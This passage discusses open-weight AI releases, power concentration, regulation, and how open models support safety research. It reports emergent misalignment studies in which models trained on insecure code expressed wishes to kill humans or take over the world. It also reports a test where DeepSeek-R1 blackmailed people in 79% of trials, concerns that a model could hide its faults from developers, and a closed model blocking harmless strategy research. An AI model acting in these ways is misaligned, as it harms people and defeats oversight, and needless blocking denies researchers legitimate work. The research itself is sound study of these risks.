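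A follower also has to be close behind the leader to act as a counterweight. Davidson and colleagues cite Davidson's estimate of a 40% chance that, once AI fully automates AI research, software improvements alone would produce three years of progress, at recent rates, within four months. In that case, a developer four months behind would have systems as outdated as GPT-2 was when ChatGPT appeared. Reading its rivals' month-old research papers would do little to make it an effective counterweight.

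Davidson and colleagues recommend different degrees of sharing for different capabilities. In their view, developers should make skills such as forecasting and political strategy public where possible, and give hacking skills to defenders of critical systems first. Several teams and outside auditors should have the strongest systems for AI research, and both the legislature and the executive should supervise military research. They accept that a single centralised project could reduce racing and improve security, but advise against one unless other risks make it necessary.

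### What released weights can and cannot do

Nobody can recall released weights, so a developer's mistakes last longer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month after release someone discovers a dangerous ability that the developer's tests missed. The developer of a closed model blocks it at once, so attackers had one month to use it. If the weights are public, attackers keep their copies and the ability stays useful until defences catch up, perhaps two years after release, which makes the exposure 24 times as long. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that export controls can still help after publication, but only if governments apply them at the right points.

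A developer can release a closed model's weights next year, but it can't take back weights it releases today, so waiting has a value that a comparison of today's risks leaves out. The permanence of a release also makes open weights a check on power. The government that took Fable offline, for example, couldn't have erased copies of K3 from private computers.

Having a model's weights is very different from being able to compete with its developer. The blogger Scott Alexander makes this point in *Open Questions On Open Weights* (Astral Codex Ten, August 2026). He had opposed OpenAI's original plan to be open because he expected powerful AI to take the form of algorithms that could leak and let anyone become a frontier laboratory. But training now takes so much computing power that most people can use an open model but not improve on it. The number of copies someone can run also matters. Davidson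 and colleagues think that a large AI company could probably afford to run millions of expert-level systems by 2030, and somebody running one copy of the same model would be no match for it.

Open releases may not be a lasting check either. *Why Open Source?* (Mladenovic, Courville and Gidel, 2026) models developers that care how far ahead of or behind their strongest competitor they are. Opening a model brings its developer outside help but also helps competitors. Suppose a follower at 70 points faces a leader at 100. If openness gives the follower three points and the leader one, the gap shrinks from 30 to 28 and the follower gains. Now suppose the leader's rival is at 95, and openness would give the leader three points and the rival eight. They would end up level, so the leader stays closed. A follower that catches up may therefore stop releasing weights just as its models become strong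 enough to balance the leader's.

Several closed developers can keep one another in check without giving everybody access. They can inspect one another's systems, supply different parts of a government, and expose a rival that gets too far ahead. This would preserve much of the protection that open weights offer against a single powerful company, while still allowing dangerous models to be withdrawn. It gives less protection against a government, because the leading closed developers are all American and subject to the same export controls. People in other countries have a further reason to want an alternative, since a balance among American companies gives them no say over those companies.

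### Does a six-month lead make open models safe?

Alexander is neutral about open weights and opposes spending political effort on a ban. He puts the closed developers' lead over open models at about six months and expects it to last. If those developers learned to control their AI while open models remained dangerous, they would have six months to warn everyone and prepare. He thinks the defenders would have the advantage even after that.

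This is a good reason not to assume that one uncontrolled open model would defeat everyone else. But it depends on the closed developers solving the control problem first, which Alexander says nobody currently knows how to do. It also depends on them spending the six months on defence. The case for protecting a lead depends on the same assumption about how leaders would use it.

Alexander worries more about misuse. He expects small disasters to come before large ones and to push governments into acting. AI should make bioterrorism twice as effective before it makes it a thousand times as effective, so an attack that killed a few people would serve as a warning. He admits that attacks are rare and AI is improving fast, so the warning might not come in time.

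An example with invented numbers shows how the speed of improvement affects the chance of an attack. Going from twice to a thousand times as effective takes about nine doublings. This example assumes an average of one AI-assisted attack a year. If effectiveness doubles every four months, the nine doublings take three years, and the chance of at least one attack in that time is 95%. If it doubles every month, they take nine months, and the chance falls to 53%.

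A warning would also come too late for models already released, because attackers would keep the weights they had even if governments banned new releases after the first attack. Alexander's approach is therefore more convincing for hacking, where defenders can often fix software within months, than for biology, where Amodei expects defence to take years.

People who defend open weights both as harmless because they are behind and as a safeguard against tyranny also need the lead to be the right size. It must be long enough that open models are harmless, but short enough that they are useful against whoever controls the leading system. Uplift to the best open-weight developer would shorten the lead and leave less time to prepare. If AI progress accelerated, however, even a constant six-month lead could become a far larger gap in capability. An open model would then pose less danger of taking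 over, but it would also be much less useful as a safeguard.

### When dispersal is worth the risk

The earlier invented example, in which uplift raises the follower's chance of arriving first from 10% to 12%, can also include the danger of concentrated power. The table shows how much the same uplift would have to lower the chance that someone seizes unchecked power for its benefit to equal its harm.

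| Effect of the uplift on accidents | Added risk of disaster | Reduction needed if seizing power is as bad as a disaster | Reduction needed if it is half as bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| Follower twice as dangerous as the leader | 0.1 points | 0.1 points | 0.2 points |
| Follower four times as dangerous | 0.3 points | 0.3 points | 0.6 points |
| Follower four times as dangerous, and the leader cuts its testing | 1.2 points | 1.2 points | 2.4 points |

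These thresholds are low when the follower is only a little less careful than the leader and the leader doesn't respond by cutting corners. Uplift is most likely to meet them when one developer is about to pull away and the recipient is independent of that developer and has enough computing power to keep up. In 2026, the lead changes every few weeks and no company seems close to pulling away, so strengthening one more follower probably has little benefit for now. That benefit would grow if AI started doing most AI research or if a government merged the leading laboratories.

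The best recipient for this purpose is often a closed developer just behind the leader, because helping it reduces the leader's advantage without making a dangerous model permanently available. Helping an open-weight developer that is far behind does less to balance power between companies, but its releases give people something to fall back on if a government restricts closed models. An assessor who fears governments more than companies could reasonably give that fallback more weight.

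### Audits and laws as a substitute

Audits and laws could provide some of this protection without helping less careful developers. A law could require companies to let outsiders check models for hidden loyalties, to share their strongest systems with several independent bodies, and to record how executives use those systems. Amodei's proposed safety tests would do less, because they cover hacking, biology and loss of control but not who controls the model. The law firm Mishcon de Reya warns in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* that restricting access may also favour large AI companies, and recommends regulating models by capability and risk instead of openness alone.

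Even ordinary testing is controversial in Washington. Sacks called Amodei's idea of a regulator "a DMV for AI", after the American offices that issue driving licences. He predicted long queues for approval and a disadvantage against China, according to Fortune's *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a DMV for AI* (2026). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has proposed an independent agency in which companies would have a significant say. This might reduce the delays, but it would also give companies influence over their own supervision.

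A regulator can itself become a gatekeeper. President Trump's order of 2 June 2026 set up a voluntary review and expressly ruled out using it to authorise compulsory licensing, as The National Law Review's *Balancing Innovation and Risk* explains. By October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) was describing the result as a de facto licensing system, and the administration still hadn't published the framework behind it. Without that framework, outsiders can't tell whether officials apply the rules fairly or use them to favour political allies.

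Davidson and colleagues therefore want legislatures, courts and ideally allied countries to share the supervision. They accept that a powerful leader could remove many of these protections on the way to seizing power, though some would be hard for one person to remove. Law is a reasonable substitute for dispersal where the main threat is a company and the courts are independent. It is a weaker substitute where the main threat is the government, and the case for tolerating some uplift to less careful developers is strongest in that situation.

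## Open models in academic and independent safety research

When research spillovers help a follower that releases its weights, safety researchers can also get a better model to study. How much this helps them depends on what they do with the weights and whether they could do the same work with older models or through a company's interface.

### What researchers can do with weights

Most users of a closed model can only send it text and read its reply. With the weights, a researcher can also:

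- read the model's *activations*, the numbers its layers produce as they process a text
- change those activations, to test whether a particular pattern causes a behaviour
- retrain the model on any data and keep copies from different stages of training
- store one version, so that other people can repeat the experiment years later.

Closed developers sometimes offer part of this. OpenAI has let customers retrain some of its models, but it keeps the resulting weights. Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* that many conclusions about language models rest on assumptions that need information currently available only for open-weight models. For instance, a researcher who gets different answers from a closed model in March and June may not know whether the developer changed the model.

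### The insecure-code experiments

In early 2025 Betley and co-authors retrained GPT-4o, a closed OpenAI model, on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. Some of its answers expressed a willingness to kill humans or a wish to take over the world, although nothing like that appeared in the training data. The researchers called this *emergent misalignment*, in which training on a narrow bad task makes a model behave badly in general.

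Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) repeated the experiment in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*. They point out that the headline figure came from eight questions that Betley's team selected afterwards because the answers were interesting. The model misbehaved in 20% of its answers to those questions, but only 6% of its answers to 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The lower figure is the better estimate of how common the behaviour was.

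Betley's team also trained models on secure code, and on insecure code that the user had requested for a legitimate purpose such as teaching. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (Giordani, 2025) reports that neither produced the effect. The teaching version contained the same answers as the harmful version, so the code alone can't explain the result. The model apparently also learned from the fact that the user hadn't asked for insecure code.

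The effect was strongest in GPT-4o and in Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct, an open-weight model from Alibaba. Discovering it didn't require open weights, since OpenAI's retraining service was enough to show it in GPT-4o, but explaining it required more access than that service provides.

### What open models added

Giordani compared three versions of Alibaba's model: the original before any safety training, the normal public version, and the version retrained on insecure code. He measured how likely each was to produce an answer in which the model wishes it could kill dangerous humans. The original and retrained versions were about equally likely to give this answer, and the public version was much less likely to. He concluded that retraining on insecure code weakens a model's safety training and lets older tendencies return.

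OpenAI's own researchers had meanwhile studied GPT-4o's activations using a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks activations down into simpler components called features (Wang, Dupré la Tour et al., 2025, *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*). From 2.1 million features, they picked 1,000 that had become more active after the harmful retraining and strengthened each one. Ten had an especially strong effect on misbehaviour. Strengthening one of these, which they called a "toxic persona", made the normal GPT-4o misbehave, and suppressing it made the retrained versions behave better.

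Wang and colleagues also found emergent misalignment in a version of GPT-4o that had never learned to refuse harmful requests. This is a problem for Giordani's explanation, because that version had less safety training to lose, but it doesn't refute it, since OpenAI had still trained the model to be a helpful assistant.

Fourteen months later, outsiders could run a similar analysis on open models. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) found related features in four open models. Strengthening a single feature made well-behaved models misbehave in up to 62% of answers. The researchers then searched a million web documents from an open training corpus for text linked to these features, and found many stories about villains and domination.

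Schreiber and Goldstein retrained 12 open models and saved copies every five steps. Only two, DeepSeek-V3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen3-235B, became reliably misaligned. In one run, DeepSeek-V3.1 had learned 93% of the coding task by step 8 of 40 and still behaved normally on other questions. Across the seven runs in which misalignment appeared, stopping before it appeared preserved an average of 93% of what the model would have learned. They couldn't look for a safe stopping point in GPT-4o because they had no access to copies from partway through its training, but training GPT-4o more gently removed about three quarters of the misalignment.

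Open weights may also let researchers predict emergent misalignment. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) used a model's activations from before retraining to predict how well it would behave on particular questions afterwards.

| Question | Access needed | Who has it |
|---|---|---|
| Does insecure code cause general misbehaviour? | A retraining service | OpenAI's customers, and anyone with open weights |
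| When in training does it start? | Copies saved during training | The developer, and anyone with open weights |
| Which features drive it? | Activations | The developer, and anyone with open weights |
| Does it undo earlier safety training? | The model before and after that training | The developer, and outsiders if it releases both versions |
| What kind of text is behind the features? | Activations and a large training corpus | The developer, and outsiders who use an open corpus |

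### The hardware problem

Publishing weights doesn't help researchers who can't run the model. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes NNsight, software for reading and changing a model's activations, and NDIF, a service that runs large open-weight models on shared computers. Researchers can send experiments to NDIF and get the results back, so they can study models too large for most university machines.

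The same work includes a survey of 184 papers on the internals of open-weight models. In 2019 and 2020, publicly released models were 2.7 times as large as the models studied in these papers, and by 2024 they were 10.3 times as large. The gap has probably not closed since, given that Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters. Making the best open model stronger may therefore do little for a university group that still works with much smaller ones.

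### How many papers use open models

In 2026 one researcher collected 521 AI safety papers and posts, mostly from 2023 to 2025. Of the 330 whose models could be classified, about 90% used at least one open model (64% used both open and closed models, and 26% used only open ones). The other 10% used only closed models. Among the most cited work, 72% used both kinds and 13% used only open models. Comparing open and closed models seems to be more useful than relying on either kind alone.

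This dataset has no breakdown by developer. The best substitute, *Who Uses Open-Weight Models?* (Dunivin, 2026), covers all of science. Dunivin used automated classifiers to find 157,446 papers from January 2023 to June 2026 whose research used a language model. The table gives the shares for the first half of 2026.

| Open-weight family | Developer | Papers using one model family | Papers using several |
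|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Alibaba | 22.0% | 62.1% |
| Llama | Meta | 8.6% | 41.3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek | 3.0% | 26.2% |
| Gemma | Google | 1.9% | 14.6% |
| Mistral | Mistral | 0.8% | 12.1% |
| GPT-OSS | OpenAI | 0.7% | 6.4% |
| Kimi | Moonshot | 0.1% | 4.8% |

About 60% of papers that used a single open-weight family used a Chinese one. Researchers in China wrote many of these papers. After adjusting for field and date, Dunivin estimated that 9% of papers with no visible link to China used a Chinese open-weight family and 18.5% used a non-Chinese one. The totals may therefore overstate Western safety researchers' dependence on Chinese models. But that dependence is probably growing, because Llama's share of papers using several families fell from 59% in 2024 to 41% in 2026. In Schreiber and Goldstein's experiment, both open models that reliably showed the effect were Chinese.

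### Whether safety research needs the strongest models

The researcher who collected the 521 safety papers and posts wanted to test leading companies' frequent claim that progress in safety depends on building more capable AI. GPT-5.6 Sol was able to score 477 of the pieces, from 1 to 4, on how much their main result depended on the strongest models of the time.

| Score | Meaning | Share of work |
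|---|---|---|
| 1 | The result needed no experiments on AI models | 12.4% |
| 2 | Weaker models were enough | 52.0% |
| 3 | Stronger models improved the work, but weaker ones also showed the main result | 32.9% |
| 4 | The result required a model at the frontier | 2.7% |

Scores varied a lot by subfield. All 43 theoretical papers scored 1 or 2, as did 86.5% of the interpretability papers. Most evaluation papers (62.5%) scored 3. One of these tested whether AI agents would blackmail people. It included the newest closed models, but also DeepSeek-R1, which resorted to blackmail in 79% of the main trials. Research on controlling and monitoring untrustworthy AI had the largest share of 4s, at 8.9%, presumably because a weak model can't do much to get around its supervisors.

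The scoring is rough: when the researcher checked ten papers by hand, the model's score matched on five and was one level off on the other five. The finding that few papers needed a frontier model is more reliable, since rewriting the instructions to favour high scores raised the share that did to only 5% in a sample of 100.

The researcher warned that these results are descriptive and don't show what would happen to safety research if AI progress stopped. The results also leave out unpublished work inside companies. Researchers also choose projects they can do with the models they have. If lack of access stopped a hundred projects from starting, none would be in the dataset, and dependence on frontier models would look low.

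An adequate model also has to resemble the systems people are worried about. Schreiber and Goldstein found that training on insecure code reliably produced misalignment only in models above 200 billion parameters, so a group that tested only small models might have concluded that there was little to find. But size isn't the whole explanation. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026), which compared eight open-weight models using other training data, found the largest change in a model with just 14 billion parameters and almost none in Alibaba's newer Qwen3.8-27B. Results from an old or small model may therefore overstate or understate the misalignment in newer or larger ones.

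### The argument against training in secret

Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project, fears that outsiders will have no models comparable to the companies' own to study when it matters most. In *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025), he estimated that companies typically had a new capability for three to nine months before announcing it. He expected them to hide AGI for longer (AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task), because they would fear that announcing it would provoke public anger and government intervention and spur competitors to move faster.

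A few dozen people would then have to judge whether the system was safe. Kokotajlo thinks some faults lead a system to hide them from its developers, and that a single one could be catastrophic in a system with enough authority. A small group in a hurry, with a strong interest in believing its system is safe, could easily miss such a fault. If the system turned out to be safe, the same few people would control it.

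He doesn't want the weights published, because terrorists could use them. He proposes that companies publish their best internal test scores and their reasons for thinking they aren't endangering the public. He also proposes that they give at least 10,000 outside researchers monitored access to every model they use internally.

One critic raised the danger of misuse and noted that companies had been unwilling to give even academics models without the usual refusals. Another commenter replied that companies could monitor this access, and that 10,000 researchers are far fewer people than the general public. The critic later agreed that monitoring could work well if each researcher had a limited allowance and people checked about one transcript in a thousand. Biology remains the hardest case, since missing a single conversation could lead to serious harm.

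The critic also argued that openness would speed up rivals by showing them which research directions work, attracting investment and giving them answers to distill. The critic suggested that information should ideally flow from reckless companies to careful ones, and not the reverse. Careful companies may also guard their secrets best, so they could lose the most from compulsory openness. This is an argument for weighting spillovers by caution.

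Kokotajlo answers that rivals will race about as hard as they can anyway, and that the Chinese government will learn the secrets by spying, as the Soviet Union did with the atomic bomb. The pauses of 2026 weaken the first point, because companies that can choose to slow down can presumably also be pushed to speed up. The second point applies much better to governments than to rival American companies. His proposals also differ in how much they would reveal. Competitors can learn from a test score that something is possible, but access to an unreleased model would also give them answers to train on.

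### Structured access as a substitute

Kokotajlo's plan is a form of *structured access*, in which outsiders use a model through a service that its developer controls. *Model access for third-parties* (2026) argues that safety groups should prioritize such access, mainly so that they can use the best models to speed up their own work. One commenter pointed out that studying a model requires other kinds of access, such as the ability to retrain it and read its activations. A company could offer these without releasing the weights, so structured access could in principle support every experiment on insecure code described above.

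In mid-2026, third-party access was much patchier. Commenters on *Model access for third-parties* reported that safeguards against hacking had seriously hindered research on controlling AI, and that Claude Fable 5 had blocked harmless work on strategy. METR had received GPT-5.6 Sol without the usual safeguards for its pre-release evaluation, but Apollo Research, another evaluator, had no access to a version of Fable 5 without its restrictions on AI research.

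Depending on a company's goodwill can also discourage researchers from criticising it. An employee of METR wasn't sure how much the organisation's rules allowed him to reveal about its access, and another commenter thought evaluators should keep quiet about special access so that companies wouldn't face more requests. A researcher who downloads DeepSeek's weights doesn't have this problem, because DeepSeek can't withdraw the model after an embarrassing result or replace it before somebody else checks the finding.

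Governments may not get academics the access they lack. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence research institute RUSI, distinguishes access for governments, independent evaluators and cybersecurity workers. A university group that wants to know why insecure code changes a model's behaviour doesn't clearly belong to any of these categories.

Commercial incentives may improve outside researchers' access. As companies grow, they will want services that are safe to use even if an employee is untrustworthy, and the same protections would make it cheaper to admit outsiders. For structured access to replace open weights in research, though, companies would also have to keep old model versions available and guarantee researchers the right to publish.

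### Whether the findings reach developers

OpenAI reproduced the insecure-code result within months and found that retraining an affected model on about 200 harmless examples restored its normal behaviour. The company had a particular reason to investigate, because Betley's team had found the problem in an OpenAI model.

It is less clear whether followers use such findings. Stopping training early costs almost nothing, unlike the expensive tests in the earlier dispute over publication, so even a careless company has little reason to refuse. The two newest models in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, from Google and Alibaba, changed least after harmful retraining. Their developers may have learned from the research, but the pattern didn't hold across the older models, and other explanations are possible, such as different training data.

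### One release with two effects

Suppose a published paper helps an open-weight follower build a better model, which the follower then releases. As in the earlier invented example, the paper raises the follower's chance of arriving first to 12% and the total risk from 6.5% to 6.8%. But safety researchers also use the model to discover something that makes AI safer. The table shows how much that discovery would have to reduce the chance of disaster to bring the total risk back to 6.5%.

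| Who uses the discovery | Reduction needed in each user's chance of disaster |
|---|---|
| Both developers | 4.4% (leader from 5% to 4.8%, follower from 20% to 19.1%) |
| Only the leader | 6.8% (from 5% to 4.7%) |
| Only the follower | 12.5% (from 20% to 17.5%) |
| Both, after the leader has cut its testing and its risk has risen to 6% | 15% (leader from 6% to 5.1%, follower from 20% to 16.9%) |

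A safety discovery matters most if it reaches the leading developer, because that developer is more likely to win the race. Open models can therefore improve safety even if the company that released them ignores everything researchers learn.

The only benefit counted here is how much the new paper improves the next open model. Researchers already have DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, and would keep them if the paper stayed secret. A month of extra progress probably adds very little for interpretability, where weaker models are usually enough, but it could add more for evaluations and control. Ending open releases altogether would set researchers back much more than keeping one paper secret, since their models would go out of date.

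Structured access to the leader's models could give researchers some of the benefit of the open release without helping the follower. If the open release led to a discovery that cut both developers' chance of disaster by 6%, the total risk would be about 6.39%. Structured access that produced only a third of that reduction, but gave the follower no help, would bring the total to 6.37%. However, the leader would have to offer that access, and most outside researchers didn't have it in mid-2026.
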